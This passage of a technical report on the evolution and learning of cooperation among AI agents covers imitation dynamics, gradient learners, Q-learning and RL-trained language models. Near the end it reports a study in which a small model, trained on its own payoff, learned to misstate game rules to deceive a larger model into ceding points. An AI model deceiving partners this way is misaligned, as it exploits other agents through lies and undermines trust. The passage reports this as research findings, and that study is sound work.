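Win-stay lose-shift can restore cooperation. In an endless game, it can resist a rare defector if b is more than 2c (see the section on direct invasion), but it has more difficulty entering a population of defectors. Under weak selection, the population spends more time playing win-stay lose-shift than ALLD only if win-stay lose-shift earns more when each makes up half the population, which requires b above 3c. Adding TFT lowers this threshold to 2c, even though the population spends almost no time playing TFT in this model, because TFT can displace the defectors and win-stay lose-shift can then replace TFT.

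The shift at the threshold is abrupt. In Imhof and colleagues' calculations for 10,000 agents with c = 1 and all four strategies, the population spent 92% of the time playing ALLD at b = 2 and 97% playing win-stay lose-shift at b = 2.5. The standard numbers used throughout this report are exactly at this threshold.

Adding one strategy can matter just as much. At b = 2, the researchers added a version of GTFT that forgives one defection in ten. It accounted for 67% of the time, and ALLD's share fell to 30%. A version that forgives a third of defections accounted for 49%, and one that forgives half accounted for only 6%.

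### Irregular cycles

Populations with more than three strategies can change much less regularly than a three-strategy cycle. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) studied mixed populations whose strategies depend on the outcome of the previous round. Small but continual invasions by mutants produced irregular oscillations in cooperation. The equations contained no randomness, so the irregularity came from competition among the strategies. When they added GTFT, average cooperation rose considerably, sometimes with long periods of steady cooperation.

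Imhof and Nowak (2010), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of direct reciprocity*, allowed every reactive strategy (p, q). At each step, the whole population uses one strategy, and a random mutant either takes over or disappears, with probabilities given by the Moran process. The population moves repeatedly among defecting, reciprocal and lenient strategies, and the long-run distribution covers the entire range of (p, q) pairs.

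They then removed individual strategies to see what each contributed. TFT contributed only weakly to the start of cooperation, because other strategies could also start it. ALLC, which always cooperates, contributed strongly to the return of defection. This suggests that preventing agents from becoming unconditional cooperators may raise the long-run share of cooperation more than making TFT easier to reach.

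### How often agents explore

All the calculations with uniform states assume that mutation is rare. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) drops this assumption and finds that intermediate mutation rates can produce much more cooperation. When strategies remember one round and mutations are rare, high levels of cooperation require b to be at least about twice c. With intermediate mutation rates, cooperation reached high levels even when b was barely larger than c. One reason is that mutation keeps strategies varied, so defectors never face only other defectors, which makes universal defection less stable.

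More mutation does not always favour cooperation, though. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) evolved strategies encoded as sets of probabilities and found that populations moved towards either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, the rate at which agents were replaced and the length of their memory. For a fleet of AI agents, the frequency of updates and the amount of variation in each one could therefore determine whether the fleet cooperates, even if the game and its payoffs stay the same.

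### When like meets like

So far, every agent has been equally likely to meet any other. In practice, agents that share an owner, a version or a location may meet each other more often. Biologists call this tendency *assortment*. It commonly arises when a population is divided into groups whose members mostly play each other. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022) models repeated games in this kind of population.

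Let a be the share of its games that an agent plays with its own kind, with random partners for the rest. In a one-shot donation game, a rare cooperator among defectors gains ab and loses c on average, so it does better than they do if

$$a > \frac{c}{b}.$$

With b = 2 and c = 1, this means playing more than half of its games with other cooperators. Repetition lowers the requirement considerably. A rare TFT agent earns (b − c)/(1 − δ) from each of its own kind and loses c to each defector, so TFT grows from any starting share if

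$$a > \frac{(1-\delta)\,c}{b-\delta c}.$$

For ten expected rounds, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, developed a general theory of how repetition and assortment combine. They found that adding only a small amount of assortment to repeated games leads to high levels of cooperation by conditional strategies. A large amount of assortment would favour cooperation even without repetition.

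In the three-strategy cycle, assortment mainly shortens the periods of defection. Suppose agents play a tenth of their games with copies of themselves whenever the population contains any, and the other assumptions for ten-round games stay the same. The cooperative share then rises from 72% to 84% in a population of 100, and from 34% to 95% in a population of 1,000. Large populations gain the most because TFT no longer has to reach more than a hundred copies by chance.

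Assortment makes the drift from TFT to ALLC less dangerous but does not stop it, since both strategies still earn 10 from every game. A rare defector starts to do better than the cooperators once ALLC's share passes 44% without assortment, about 51% with a = 0.1, and about 68% with a = 0.3. A population of pure ALLC becomes safe from rare defectors only when a reaches one half.

### Starting again after a disagreement

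Making defectors start their relationships over can also change the cycle. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) models agents that each have a fixed sequence of m moves and repeat the last one indefinitely. Two partners go through their sequences together until their moves differ, and then both start again from the beginning.

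With b = 2 and c = 1, a sequence that cooperates from the start cannot last, because a defector would earn 2 in every round. If the sequence opens with one defection, someone who cheats in the second round earns 0 and then 2, which averages 1 a round, the same as steady cooperation. With two opening defections, the cheat earns 0, 0 and 2, an average of 2/3. Very patient agents therefore need at least two rounds of mutual defection before they start cooperating. Russell and colleagues call these opening rounds the *hazing period*. In a donation game, its minimum length is the smallest whole number greater than c/(b − c).

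Longer sequences make universal defection less likely. For these payoffs and very patient agents, at most 1/(m − 1) of the possible starting mixtures lead to it. This limit is one sixth when m = 7 and approaches zero as the sequences get longer. The number of stable cooperative sequences also doubles with each additional move, reaching 16 at m = 7.

Most of these populations don't reach the best outcome, however. In simulations from 100,000 starting mixtures, the sequences that the most mixtures led to had longer hazing periods than necessary. The most efficient sequence begins to cooperate as soon as it safely can, but fewer mixtures led to it as m grew. Other stable sequences exploit it by defecting in some of the rounds where it cooperates.

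Neutral drift does not threaten these sequences the way it threatens TFT. The restart is a rule of the game, so a mutant cannot lose the ability to punish. Any mutant with a different sequence will also disagree with the residents at some point, which affects its payoff. This protection depends on the rule working reliably. If partners sometimes have to restart even though their moves match, lengthening the sequence no longer reduces the attraction of defection to zero. With b = 2 and c = 1, no cooperative sequence is stable once false restarts happen in half of all rounds.

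The model uses the replicator equation, with an infinite population and no mutation. Its percentages are therefore shares of starting points and do not directly give the share of time a finite population would spend cooperating.

### When the payoffs evolve too

All of these models keep b and c fixed, but successful cooperation may itself lead agents to take on larger joint tasks with more at stake. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, simulated populations of 100 in which mutations could change an agent's payoffs as well as its strategy. The populations played an endless donation game that started with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. Mutations that increased the benefit also increased the cost, along the line

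$$b = 1.25\,c + 1.75.$$

At first, cooperative strategies dominated. When everyone cooperates, an agent with a larger difference between benefit and cost (b − c) gets a higher payoff, so selection favoured mutations that raised both. But as both grew, the benefit became smaller relative to the cost. Because a defector avoids the whole cost, defecting became more advantageous until defectors took over. The populations ended up mostly defecting in a game where mutual cooperation would have given them higher payoffs than ever. In many cases, their average payoff fell below its original level.

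Stewart and Plotkin explain the collapse by working out which strategies are robust, meaning that selection favours no mutant against them. They consider strategies that depend on both players' last moves. A strategy that cooperates with its own copies is robust in their model if

$$p_{DC} < \frac{b}{c}\,(1-p_{CD}) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{DD} < \left(\frac{b}{c}-1\right)(1-p_{CD}),$$

where each p is the chance of cooperating after the outcome in its subscript, with the agent's own move first. As b/c falls, fewer cooperative strategies satisfy these conditions. The following shares come from their conditions for cooperative and defecting strategies, with the probabilities that each type leaves open drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

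| Cost | Benefit | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Cooperative strategies that are robust | Defecting strategies that are robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 71% | 13% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 18% | 32% |

When the cost is 5, the payoff for mutual cooperation is 50% higher than it was at the start, but robust cooperators are no longer more common than robust defectors.

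The collapse also happened under weak selection and when payoffs changed less often than strategies. Whether cooperation collapsed depended on how benefits and costs were linked. Cooperation survived when mutations could raise the benefit without raising the cost. When mutations to an agent's own payoffs made the cost rise faster than the benefit, selection favoured smaller stakes, and cooperation became more common even though it yielded smaller payoffs.

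In another version, Stewart and Plotkin let exploited cooperators evolve to recover part of the benefit they had given away. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the game then changed into a *snowdrift game*, in which an agent does better by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too. Agents mostly took turns cooperating and defecting.

### What a snapshot misses

Suppose an operator observes two fleets of 100 agents, all of them cooperating. The fleets differ only in the probability that a TFT mutant would take over a population of defectors, which is 0.05 in the first fleet, as in the worked example, and 0.005 in the second. Over the long run, the first fleet cooperates 84% of the time and the second 34%, because defection lasts longer on average in the second fleet once it begins. Their periods of cooperation look the same and last equally long on average, so the operator could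 not detect the difference by observing the fleets while they cooperate.

The operator could test for this difference by starting a separate copy of each fleet with every agent defecting, introducing reciprocators, and recording how often they take over. The test would need many trials, because even in the first fleet only one introduced reciprocator in 20 would take over.

A different test can show whether a period of cooperation is close to ending by measuring how long a community takes to eliminate a single cheater. In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) ran this test on simulated communities whose members and connections changed over time. As conditions gradually worsened and the risk of collapse rose, the communities took longer on average to eliminate the cheater.

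The same warning sign should appear when ALLC drifts into a TFT population. If everyone plays TFT, a lone defector earns 8 points less than the cooperators in a ten-round game. If 40% play ALLC, the defector earns 0.8 points less, so selection removes it much more slowly. Until the defector arrives, everyone cooperates in both populations. An operator who regularly adds a few defectors to a test copy of the fleet and measures how long they last could notice the change before real defectors start to spread.

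## When every agent follows its own payoff gradient

In the population models so far, a strategy spreads when agents copy it or when its users leave more copies of themselves. An agent that learns from its own payoffs instead works out which small change in its behaviour would earn it more against its current partners, and makes that change. It can end up with a strategy that no one in the population has ever used, and it can become less like a partner that is doing better. Suppose an ALLD agent meets a TFT agent in the ten-round game and earns 2 while TFT loses 1. An imitator would copy ALLD. But the ALLD agent would earn more against TFT by cooperating, so learning moves it toward cooperation.

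Learners also all update at once, so each agent adjusts to strategies that the others are changing in the same step. In the Moran process, only one agent changes its strategy at each step.

### What sets the direction of learning

Wolfe and Plotkin worked out this process for reactive strategies in a donation game that never ends. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the long-run cooperation rates of two partners. Each agent cooperates with probability q after a defection, and with a probability larger by r after cooperation, so

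$$x_1 = q_1 + r_1x_2, \qquad x_2 = q_2 + r_2x_1.$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$x_1 = \frac{q_1+r_1q_2}{1-r_1r_2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{q_2+r_2q_1}{1-r_1r_2},$$

and agent 1's payoff per round is $\pi = bx_2 - cx_1$.

The gradient consists of the rates at which agent 1's payoff changes as it raises $p_1$ or $q_1$. It can be written as

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial p_1} = \frac{(br_2-c)\,x_2}{1-r_1r_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial q_1} = \frac{(br_2-c)\,(1-x_2)}{1-r_1r_2}.$$

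Both components contain the factor $br_2 - c$, which is the net value of one more act of cooperation, as in the section on direct invasion. Its sign depends only on the partner, so an agent gains by raising both p and q when the partner's r is above c/b, and by lowering both when it is below.

The remaining factors set how fast p and q change. An agent uses p only after its partner has cooperated, so p changes in proportion to $x_2$. It uses q only after its partner has defected, so q changes in proportion to $1-x_2$. Among defectors, q therefore falls quickly while p hardly moves, and the result below depends on this difference in speed.

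### From random strategies to defection or generosity

In the main simulation, 2,500 agents played with b = 1 and c = 1/2, the same ratio as in this report's standard numbers. Each agent's p and q started at random values drawn uniformly between 0.001 and 0.999. Both stayed within these limits throughout, which amounts to a small error rate. At each step, every agent computed its exact average gradient against the whole population and moved along it by a distance proportional to its own fixed learning rate.

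When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended at ALLD. When the rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, it ended close to GTFT with q near 1/2. The two set-ups were otherwise identical, and in both the agents were selfish and did not look ahead.

In both populations, forgiveness collapses first. Only one random strategy in eight has r above 1/2, so most partners don't reward cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated that the initial gradient points towards lower p and q for every possible strategy. Fast learners soon reach the minimum q. As defectors fill the population, the gradient turns until it points almost entirely towards lower q. In a population made up entirely of ALLD, q falls 999 times as fast as p.

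Slow learners matter because of this change in the gradient's direction. They barely move while the gradient still points towards lower p as well as lower q, and by the time they have moved far, they are losing almost only q. A slow learner that started with high p and high q therefore reaches low q with its p intact, which makes it nearly a TFT agent. With equal learning rates, every agent loses p in the early phase.

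The population then enters what the researchers call the *transient unforgiving state*, in which every q is at its minimum and only p varies. In this state, the population with unequal rates has more agents at ALLD and a lower mean p, but it also has some agents with higher p than any in the other population. A few strong reciprocators have a large effect on one another because the factor $1/(1-r_1r_2)$ is very large when both r values are near 1.

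From this point, the population with equal learning rates moved to ALLD. In the population with unequal rates, agents near TFT gained from playing each other and began to forgive before the agents at ALLD had moved. The rest followed at around step 4,600. By step 5,800, every agent had reached the maximum p, and the average q was 0.41. The fast learners, which had been the first to become less cooperative, were also the first to get near GTFT.

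To find out when the outcome is settled, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the learning rates when each population entered the unforgiving state. The population that had arrived with unequal rates still reached GTFT when all its members then learned at the same, sufficiently low rate, and the one that had arrived with equal rates still ended at ALLD after its rates became unequal. So unequal rates affect the outcome early on, by preserving reciprocity through the collapse.

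### Two theorems

The first theorem concerns the unforgiving state. Let $r_i$ be agent i's degree of reciprocity, and let ε = 0.001 be the smallest probability allowed. The condition for recovery uses the average

$$P - Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (br_i-c)(1+r_i),$$

where P collects the positive terms, from agents with r above c/b, and Q collects the size of the negative ones. The condition for collapse uses a second average, U. It has the same terms, except that each positive one is divided by $(1-(1-2\varepsilon)r_i)^2$. **Theorem 1** says that if U < 0, the population reaches ALLD in finitely many steps. If P > Q and q stays fixed at its minimum, the population reaches TFT in finitely many steps. Both halves hold for any mixture of learning rates.

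The proof of the TFT half starts with an agent at ALLD, whose gradient is proportional to P − Q. If that agent gains by raising p, every other agent gains at least as much. A gradient step therefore moves every agent towards higher p, which raises P − Q further, and the same happens at every later step. With b = 2 and c = 1, a TFT agent contributes about 2 to the sum and an ALLD agent contributes −1, so a population with only these two strategies meets the condition when more than a third of its agents play TFT.

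Requiring q to stay fixed is artificial, because once every agent has r above c/b, every agent also gains by raising q. A real population of learners would therefore leave the unforgiving state before reaching TFT. Wolfe and Plotkin expect it to move toward GTFT instead, and it does in their simulations, but they haven't proved it. The ALLD half of the result doesn't require q to stay fixed, because an agent that gains by lowering p also gains by lowering q.

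The gap between the two conditions is also wide. Dividing by such a small number gives each strong reciprocator so much weight in U that a single TFT agent among 2,499 defectors keeps U positive. Neither simulated population met either condition when it entered the unforgiving state. The one with equal rates met the condition for collapse by step 1,900, and the other left the state before meeting the condition for recovery. The theorem explains the forces acting on the populations, but it would not have predicted either run from the start.

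**Theorem 2** concerns populations in which every agent has the maximum p and only q varies. If c/b < 1 − 2ε, the only such population with no gradient in q is one where every agent has

$$q = 1-\frac{c}{b}-\varepsilon,$$

which is GTFT with q = 0.499 in the main simulation. Two agents with different q give different weight to the same partners, so they cannot both be at rest unless every partner is neutral, with r exactly equal to c/b. This is also the most an agent can forgive without inviting defectors, so selfish learning takes the population right up to the generosity limit.

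### How GTFT responds to a disturbance

When every agent plays GTFT, none can raise its payoff by changing its strategy, because its partners' strategies give it the same payoff whatever it does. The payoff gradient is therefore zero, but the population is not locally stable. If everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, r drops below c/b and every agent gains by cooperating less.

Wolfe and Plotkin proved that if all agents share one strategy with r < c/b and one learning rate η, with $\eta b \le (1-c/b)^2$, then r stays below c/b and neither p nor q ever rises again. The main simulation satisfies this condition, with $\eta b = 0.2$ and $(1-c/b)^2 = 0.25$. When the researchers raised every agent's q by one millionth, the population with equal rates left GTFT and fell to the unforgiving state, from which it moves to ALLD by Theorem 1. A population with unequal rates also left GTFT but returned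 after a long detour, again because slow learners kept their high p.

That proof covers only agents that all shift together, so they also simulated less orderly disturbances, with 500 runs at equal rates and 500 at unequal rates. In each run, they started with 250 agents at GTFT and moved a random share of them, from 1% to all, by up to 0.01 in random directions. No agent returned to the maximum p in any run with equal rates, while every agent did in every run with unequal rates.

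### Copies that start out cooperative

These simulations start from random strategies or from a slightly disturbed GTFT. A developer who deploys a cooperative model starts instead with many copies of one trained strategy. If the copies also share a learning rate, the gradient is simple enough that we can work out how their strategies change.

For identical agents, p and q always move in the same direction, and their speeds are in the ratio q to 1 − p. It follows that

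$$(1-p)^2 + q^2$$

stays constant as long as the steps are small. On a chart of p against q, the population moves along a circle centred on TFT. It moves towards more cooperation if r starts above c/b and towards less if r starts below.

Copies of an unconditional cooperator, such as Tennant and colleagues' Utilitarian model, have r near 0. Their p falls first while q stays high, and then q falls too. With the main simulation's payoffs and a learning rate of 0.2, they go from almost full cooperation to ALLD in 12 steps.

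Copies with GPT-4o's rates in the sequential dilemma (p = 0.98 and q = 0.02) start with r = 0.96, far above the threshold. If the steps are small, p rises to its maximum, and then q slowly rises to the generosity limit. These agents keep cooperating, but learning gradually reduces their margin of safety until a change of one millionth could make cooperation collapse.

Large learning steps can make cooperation collapse even among strong reciprocators. In an endless game, rare mistakes halve cooperation between TFT agents, and a little forgiveness restores most of it. The payoff gradient in q, the probability of cooperating after the other agent defects, is therefore extremely steep. With a learning rate of 0.2, identical TFT agents overshoot the generosity limit and become ALLC in a single step, then collapse as the unconditional cooperators do. In this set-up, the learning rate must be below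 about 0.008 to avoid the overshoot.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, make a similar comparison for a single pair of learners in a game without mistakes. Two ALLC players learn to defect against each other, whereas two TFT players keep cooperating. Both pairs cooperate fully at the start, so their initial level of cooperation does not predict whether cooperation will last.

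Wolfe and Plotkin write that variation in learning rates can preserve high reciprocity but cannot create it. This suggests that unequal learning rates would not save a population of trained unconditional cooperators (ALLC), but their formula allows an exception. When an ALLC agent is surrounded by defectors, its q falls while its p stays the same, so it turns into a TFT agent. If fast learners defect while slow ones are still close to ALLC, the slow ones should become TFT agents. Whether there would be enough of them to restore cooperation is an open question.

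When one operator fine-tunes a fleet with a single training script, the agents probably learn at nearly equal rates. Their effective rates could still differ if some agents handle fewer tasks and so receive fewer updates.

### Noise, partners and payoffs

Like unequal learning rates, random noise can rescue cooperation in a population. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to every update in a population with equal learning rates, it also ended near GTFT. But of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners that played only each other, 98.9% fell below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, and the rest stayed near full cooperation.

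They also varied the payoffs, the spread of learning rates and the population size, running 25 populations for each combination. Cooperation became more common as b/c rose. At some intermediate ratios it appeared only if learning rates varied enough, and at some low ratios it never appeared. Populations of 10 gave mixed results across much of the range. In populations of 1,000, a sharp boundary separated the combinations that led to GTFT from those that led to ALLD, because a large random sample of starting strategies always contains about the same share of strong reciprocators.

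McAvoy and colleagues had already found that selfish agents that learn at equal rates can cooperate if they keep changing partners. Their 1,000 agents used *memory-one* strategies, which respond to both players' last moves, and played games that averaged 10,000 rounds. The payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner. After each game, both players took a small step along the gradient of their own payoff against that partner. In fixed pairs, the average payoff fell to just above 1, and only a few pairs cooperated. When agents met a random partner each time, the average fell at first and then rose to 3, which means that every agent had learned to cooperate.

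The path resembles the one in the later simulations. Most agents first drift towards ALLD, while some stay near TFT. Once defection is common, those few make cooperating worthwhile for everyone they meet. The result also held when agents did not know their gradient and instead tried a nearby strategy, keeping it if it earned more against the current partner. This matters for applying the theory because no deployed agent can compute its exact gradient against a whole population.

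It is less clear why these equal learners succeeded where Wolfe and Plotkin's failed. The later paper attributes the success to the brief encounters. But McAvoy and colleagues also solved an equation for an infinite population of reactive agents, in which only the average gradient matters and chance plays no part, and that population came close to full cooperation too. The different payoffs, the much smaller learning rate (0.001) or the starting strategies may explain the difference. McAvoy and colleagues mostly drew starting strategies from a distribution that favours probabilities near 0 and 1. It gives about 4% of reactive agents p above 0.9 and q below 0.1, compared with 1% when all values are equally likely.

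In either model, changing partners does not help if everyone starts at ALLD, so the starting population needs some variety. Frequent changes of partner can also do harm in other games. In a game where two players prefer different joint activities, fixed pairs quickly settled on an arrangement, but agents with changing partners had trouble doing so.

Different learning rates don't generally solve the problem either. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) simulated agents that learn where to move around a shared resource. Collective welfare fell most when cooperators learned fast and defectors learned slowly.

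### Reinforcement learners with one round of memory

Reactive strategies do not include win-stay lose-shift or *grim trigger*, whose one-round version cooperates only after both players cooperated. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when reinforcement learners can settle on such strategies in the repeated donation game.

The agents use Q-learning. Each one keeps an estimate of the long-run value of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. It picks an action at random with probability e, the exploration rate, and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a reward by δ. This discount factor plays the same role as the continuation probability, so δ denotes both.

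A strategy is stable if, when everyone follows it, the action it prescribes after every outcome has a strictly higher value than the alternative. Learners that start close enough to such a strategy will return to it. Geng and colleagues proved this for Q-learning and for actor-critic learning, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

ALLD always passes and ALLC always fails. TFT fails as well, because the best reply to it is to cooperate always or never, as the section on direct invasion showed. Grim trigger passes if

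$$\frac{2c}{b(1-e)(2-e)} < \delta < \frac{2c}{(1-e)(be+2c)},$$

and win-stay lose-shift passes if e < 1 − c/b and

$$\delta > \frac{c}{(1-e)\,(b(1-e)-c)}.$$

As exploration becomes rare, the lower limits approach c/b for grim trigger and c/(b − c) for win-stay lose-shift. The second is the same condition under which win-stay lose-shift resists a rare defector. With c = 1, the formulas give these ranges of δ:

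| b | Exploration rate | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | above 0.51 | never |
| 2 | 10% | above 0.58 | never |
| 3 | 1% | 0.34 to 0.995 | above 0.51 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.39 to 0.966 | above 0.65 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.25 to 0.990 | above 0.34 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.29 to 0.926 | above 0.43 |

At the standard payoffs, grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy in the table that these learners can keep, but a single exploratory defection ends cooperation until both agents happen to explore at once. The upper limit on δ exists because, when b is 3 or more, a sufficiently patient agent does better by trying to restart cooperation than by continuing to defect, so it abandons the strategy.

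Learners won't necessarily find a particular strategy that passes the test, since ALLD passes too. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, measured how often two learners reach each strategy that passes. They used a close relative of Q-learning and removed all randomness from the updates. From random starting values, at most 40% to 50% of pairs ended at win-stay lose-shift, and only if the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1.

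They then restored the randomness by letting agents learn from limited batches of experience. The share that reached win-stay lose-shift rose above 80% and approached 100% in many settings. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that chance fluctuations dislodge learners from ALLD and grim trigger more easily than from win-stay lose-shift. Geng and colleagues likewise saw agents that started at ALLD move to win-stay lose-shift, with b = 5, δ = 0.999 and batches of 64 rounds.

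Outcomes also depend on the details of learning. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself moves from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift if its initial value estimates are high enough and its learning rate is small enough. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) shows that, for another method in this family, the learning rate does not affect which strategies are equilibria but changes how many starting points lead to each. In Wolfe and Plotkin's work, learning rates likewise change which resting point the population reaches without changing the resting points themselves.

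Learning, like imitation, can produce cycles. When Geng and colleagues let agents choose among 100 reactive strategies with b = 5, the population moved from ALLD through TFT to GTFT. It then cycled indefinitely among GTFT, ALLC and a strategy that does the opposite of TFT. Unlike the imitation cycle, this one never returned to ALLD, and cooperation stayed close to 100%.

### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

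Learners can also appear to cooperate stably when cooperation is not in their interest at all. In the one-shot donation game, Geng and colleagues found that two Q-learners with the same, sufficiently optimistic starting values keep cooperating if

$$e < 1-\sqrt{c/b},$$

which is 29% when b = 2 and c = 1. At an exploration rate of 1%, their formula makes cooperation the preferred action 99.5% of the time.

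This happens because agents update their estimate of an action's value only when they take that action. While both prefer to cooperate, they seldom try defecting, so their estimate of its value changes slowly. If that estimate ever overtakes the one for cooperating, both switch to defection together and earn nothing. The estimate for defecting then falls quickly, and both switch back. Neither agent learns that defecting alone would earn it more, because they almost always defect at the same time.

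A model trained to cooperate might start in a similar position, with a high estimate of what cooperation earns and a low chance of trying anything else. An operator could check for this by raising the agents' exploration rate in a test copy. In this game, cooperation disappears once exploration passes the threshold, whereas win-stay lose-shift with b = 4 and δ = 0.99 remains stable at an exploration rate of 30%.

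## Reinforcement learning on language models that start out cooperative

Language models begin with habits from their earlier training, and in many games those habits are cooperative, whereas the learners in the previous section began with random strategies or with probabilities that researchers had chosen. A few research groups have trained such models to increase their own payoffs against partners that were also learning, and the cooperation mostly disappeared.

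### What small networks learned

Two earlier studies of smaller learners used *naive multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which each agent trains on its own reward as if the others were a fixed part of its surroundings. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that Q-learning agents tended to end up always defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in simple video games. In one game, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. How cooperative the wolves became depended on settings such as the size of that bonus, so learning did not always lead to defection.

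Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, dropped the assumption of a fixed partner. Under their method, LOLA, agent 1 adjusts its parameters $\theta_1$ to raise the payoff it would get after its partner's next learning step:

$$V^1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\big).$$

Here $V^1$ and $V^2$ are the two agents' expected payoffs, $\theta_2$ holds the partner's parameters, and η is the partner's learning rate. The partner's learning step depends on $\theta_1$, so agent 1 can gain by changing what its partner learns.

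The gradient formula from the previous section suggests why this favours reciprocity, since a partner learns to cooperate more only if agent 1's degree of reciprocity r is above c/b. A naive learner ignores this effect, but a LOLA agent accounts for it, so it has a reason to raise its own r. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat (TFT) when their policies are tables of probabilities.

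Researchers call this approach *opponent shaping*. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because each agent assumes its partner is a naive learner even when the partner also uses LOLA. LOLA also requires too much computation for language models, since the amount grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a method that needs less computation, after first measuring the effects of naive training.

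### Three games for language models

Piche and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompt labels the moves A and B and never names the game, so that models are less likely to rely on textbook answers.

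In *Split No-Comm*, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points, depending on its type and the player, and both players can see all the values. At least one type is worth more to one player than to the other. The players simultaneously claim a number of each type, and if the claims exceed the supply, each player gets a share in proportion to its claim.

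*Trust-and-Split* adds private information and conversation. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims any number of the ten coins. Before the next round, both see the hands and the claims, so a player can detect a lie and respond to it.

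The players do best overall if they tell the truth and give every coin to the player with the winning hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, and since each holds the winning hand half the time, both average 50 a round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing hand, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand gives up its five coins, it loses 5 points and its partner gains 50. The partner therefore gains ten times what the cooperating player loses, compared with twice as much in this report's standard donation game.

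For naive training, the researchers used a version of GRPO suited to long games. Each group consisted of several complete games with the same random hands or item values. Training made a move more likely if the player's discounted payoff from that turn onwards was higher than its average payoff in the other games of the group. Both players were copies of the current model, so a model's partner changed whenever the model did.

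### What selfish training does

The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. All of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, Qwen models did better than greedy players for a while before collapsing into greedy play, but Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to it. In Split No-Comm, the trained models claimed as much as possible of every item, including those worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

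Two simple explanations don't seem to fit. The first is that training ignored the later effects of each move. That probably happened with Tennant and colleagues' selfish model, but Piche and colleagues credited moves with later payoffs as well. The second is that the models worked backwards from a known last round, but the researchers found no difference when the game's length was random.

The theory of selfish gradients, in which cooperating benefits a learner only if its partner reciprocates, is a better explanation. The models' early payoffs show that they often cooperated, but not that their cooperation depended on what their partners did. If a model cooperates 80% of the time whatever its partner did, a copy of it gains nothing by cooperating. Self-play also removes the variation among learners that, as the previous section showed, can preserve reciprocity.

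When Piche and colleagues instead trained each copy in Trust-and-Split on the two players' combined payoff, the agents learned to cooperate, and pairs of them earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. Against the greedy agents, they earned only 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6. A cooperator that claimed all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand would have averaged 25, so these models must sometimes have claimed fewer with that hand.

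By the rare-mutant test, greedy agents could invade a population of these cooperators, but at first they would earn only slightly more than the cooperators, 50.6 points against 49.9. The greedy agent's partner loses far more than the greedy agent gains, earning 32.4 points less than it would with another cooperator. An operator who watched only for unusually high earners might therefore miss the first greedy agents.

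### A small model learns to deceive a larger one

Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. The larger model's weights stayed frozen, and it used little reasoning before each move. The Qwen model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than its partner, and the gap kept growing.

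It did this partly by misstating the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, for example, it would say that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims, and its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, produced similar exploitation after about 150 steps.

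The greedy agents in self-play were honest about their hands, probably because lying gains nothing against a partner that claims every coin anyway. A trusting partner makes lying worthwhile, so how a cooperative model responds to messages may determine what its partners learn to say.

### How Advantage Alignment works

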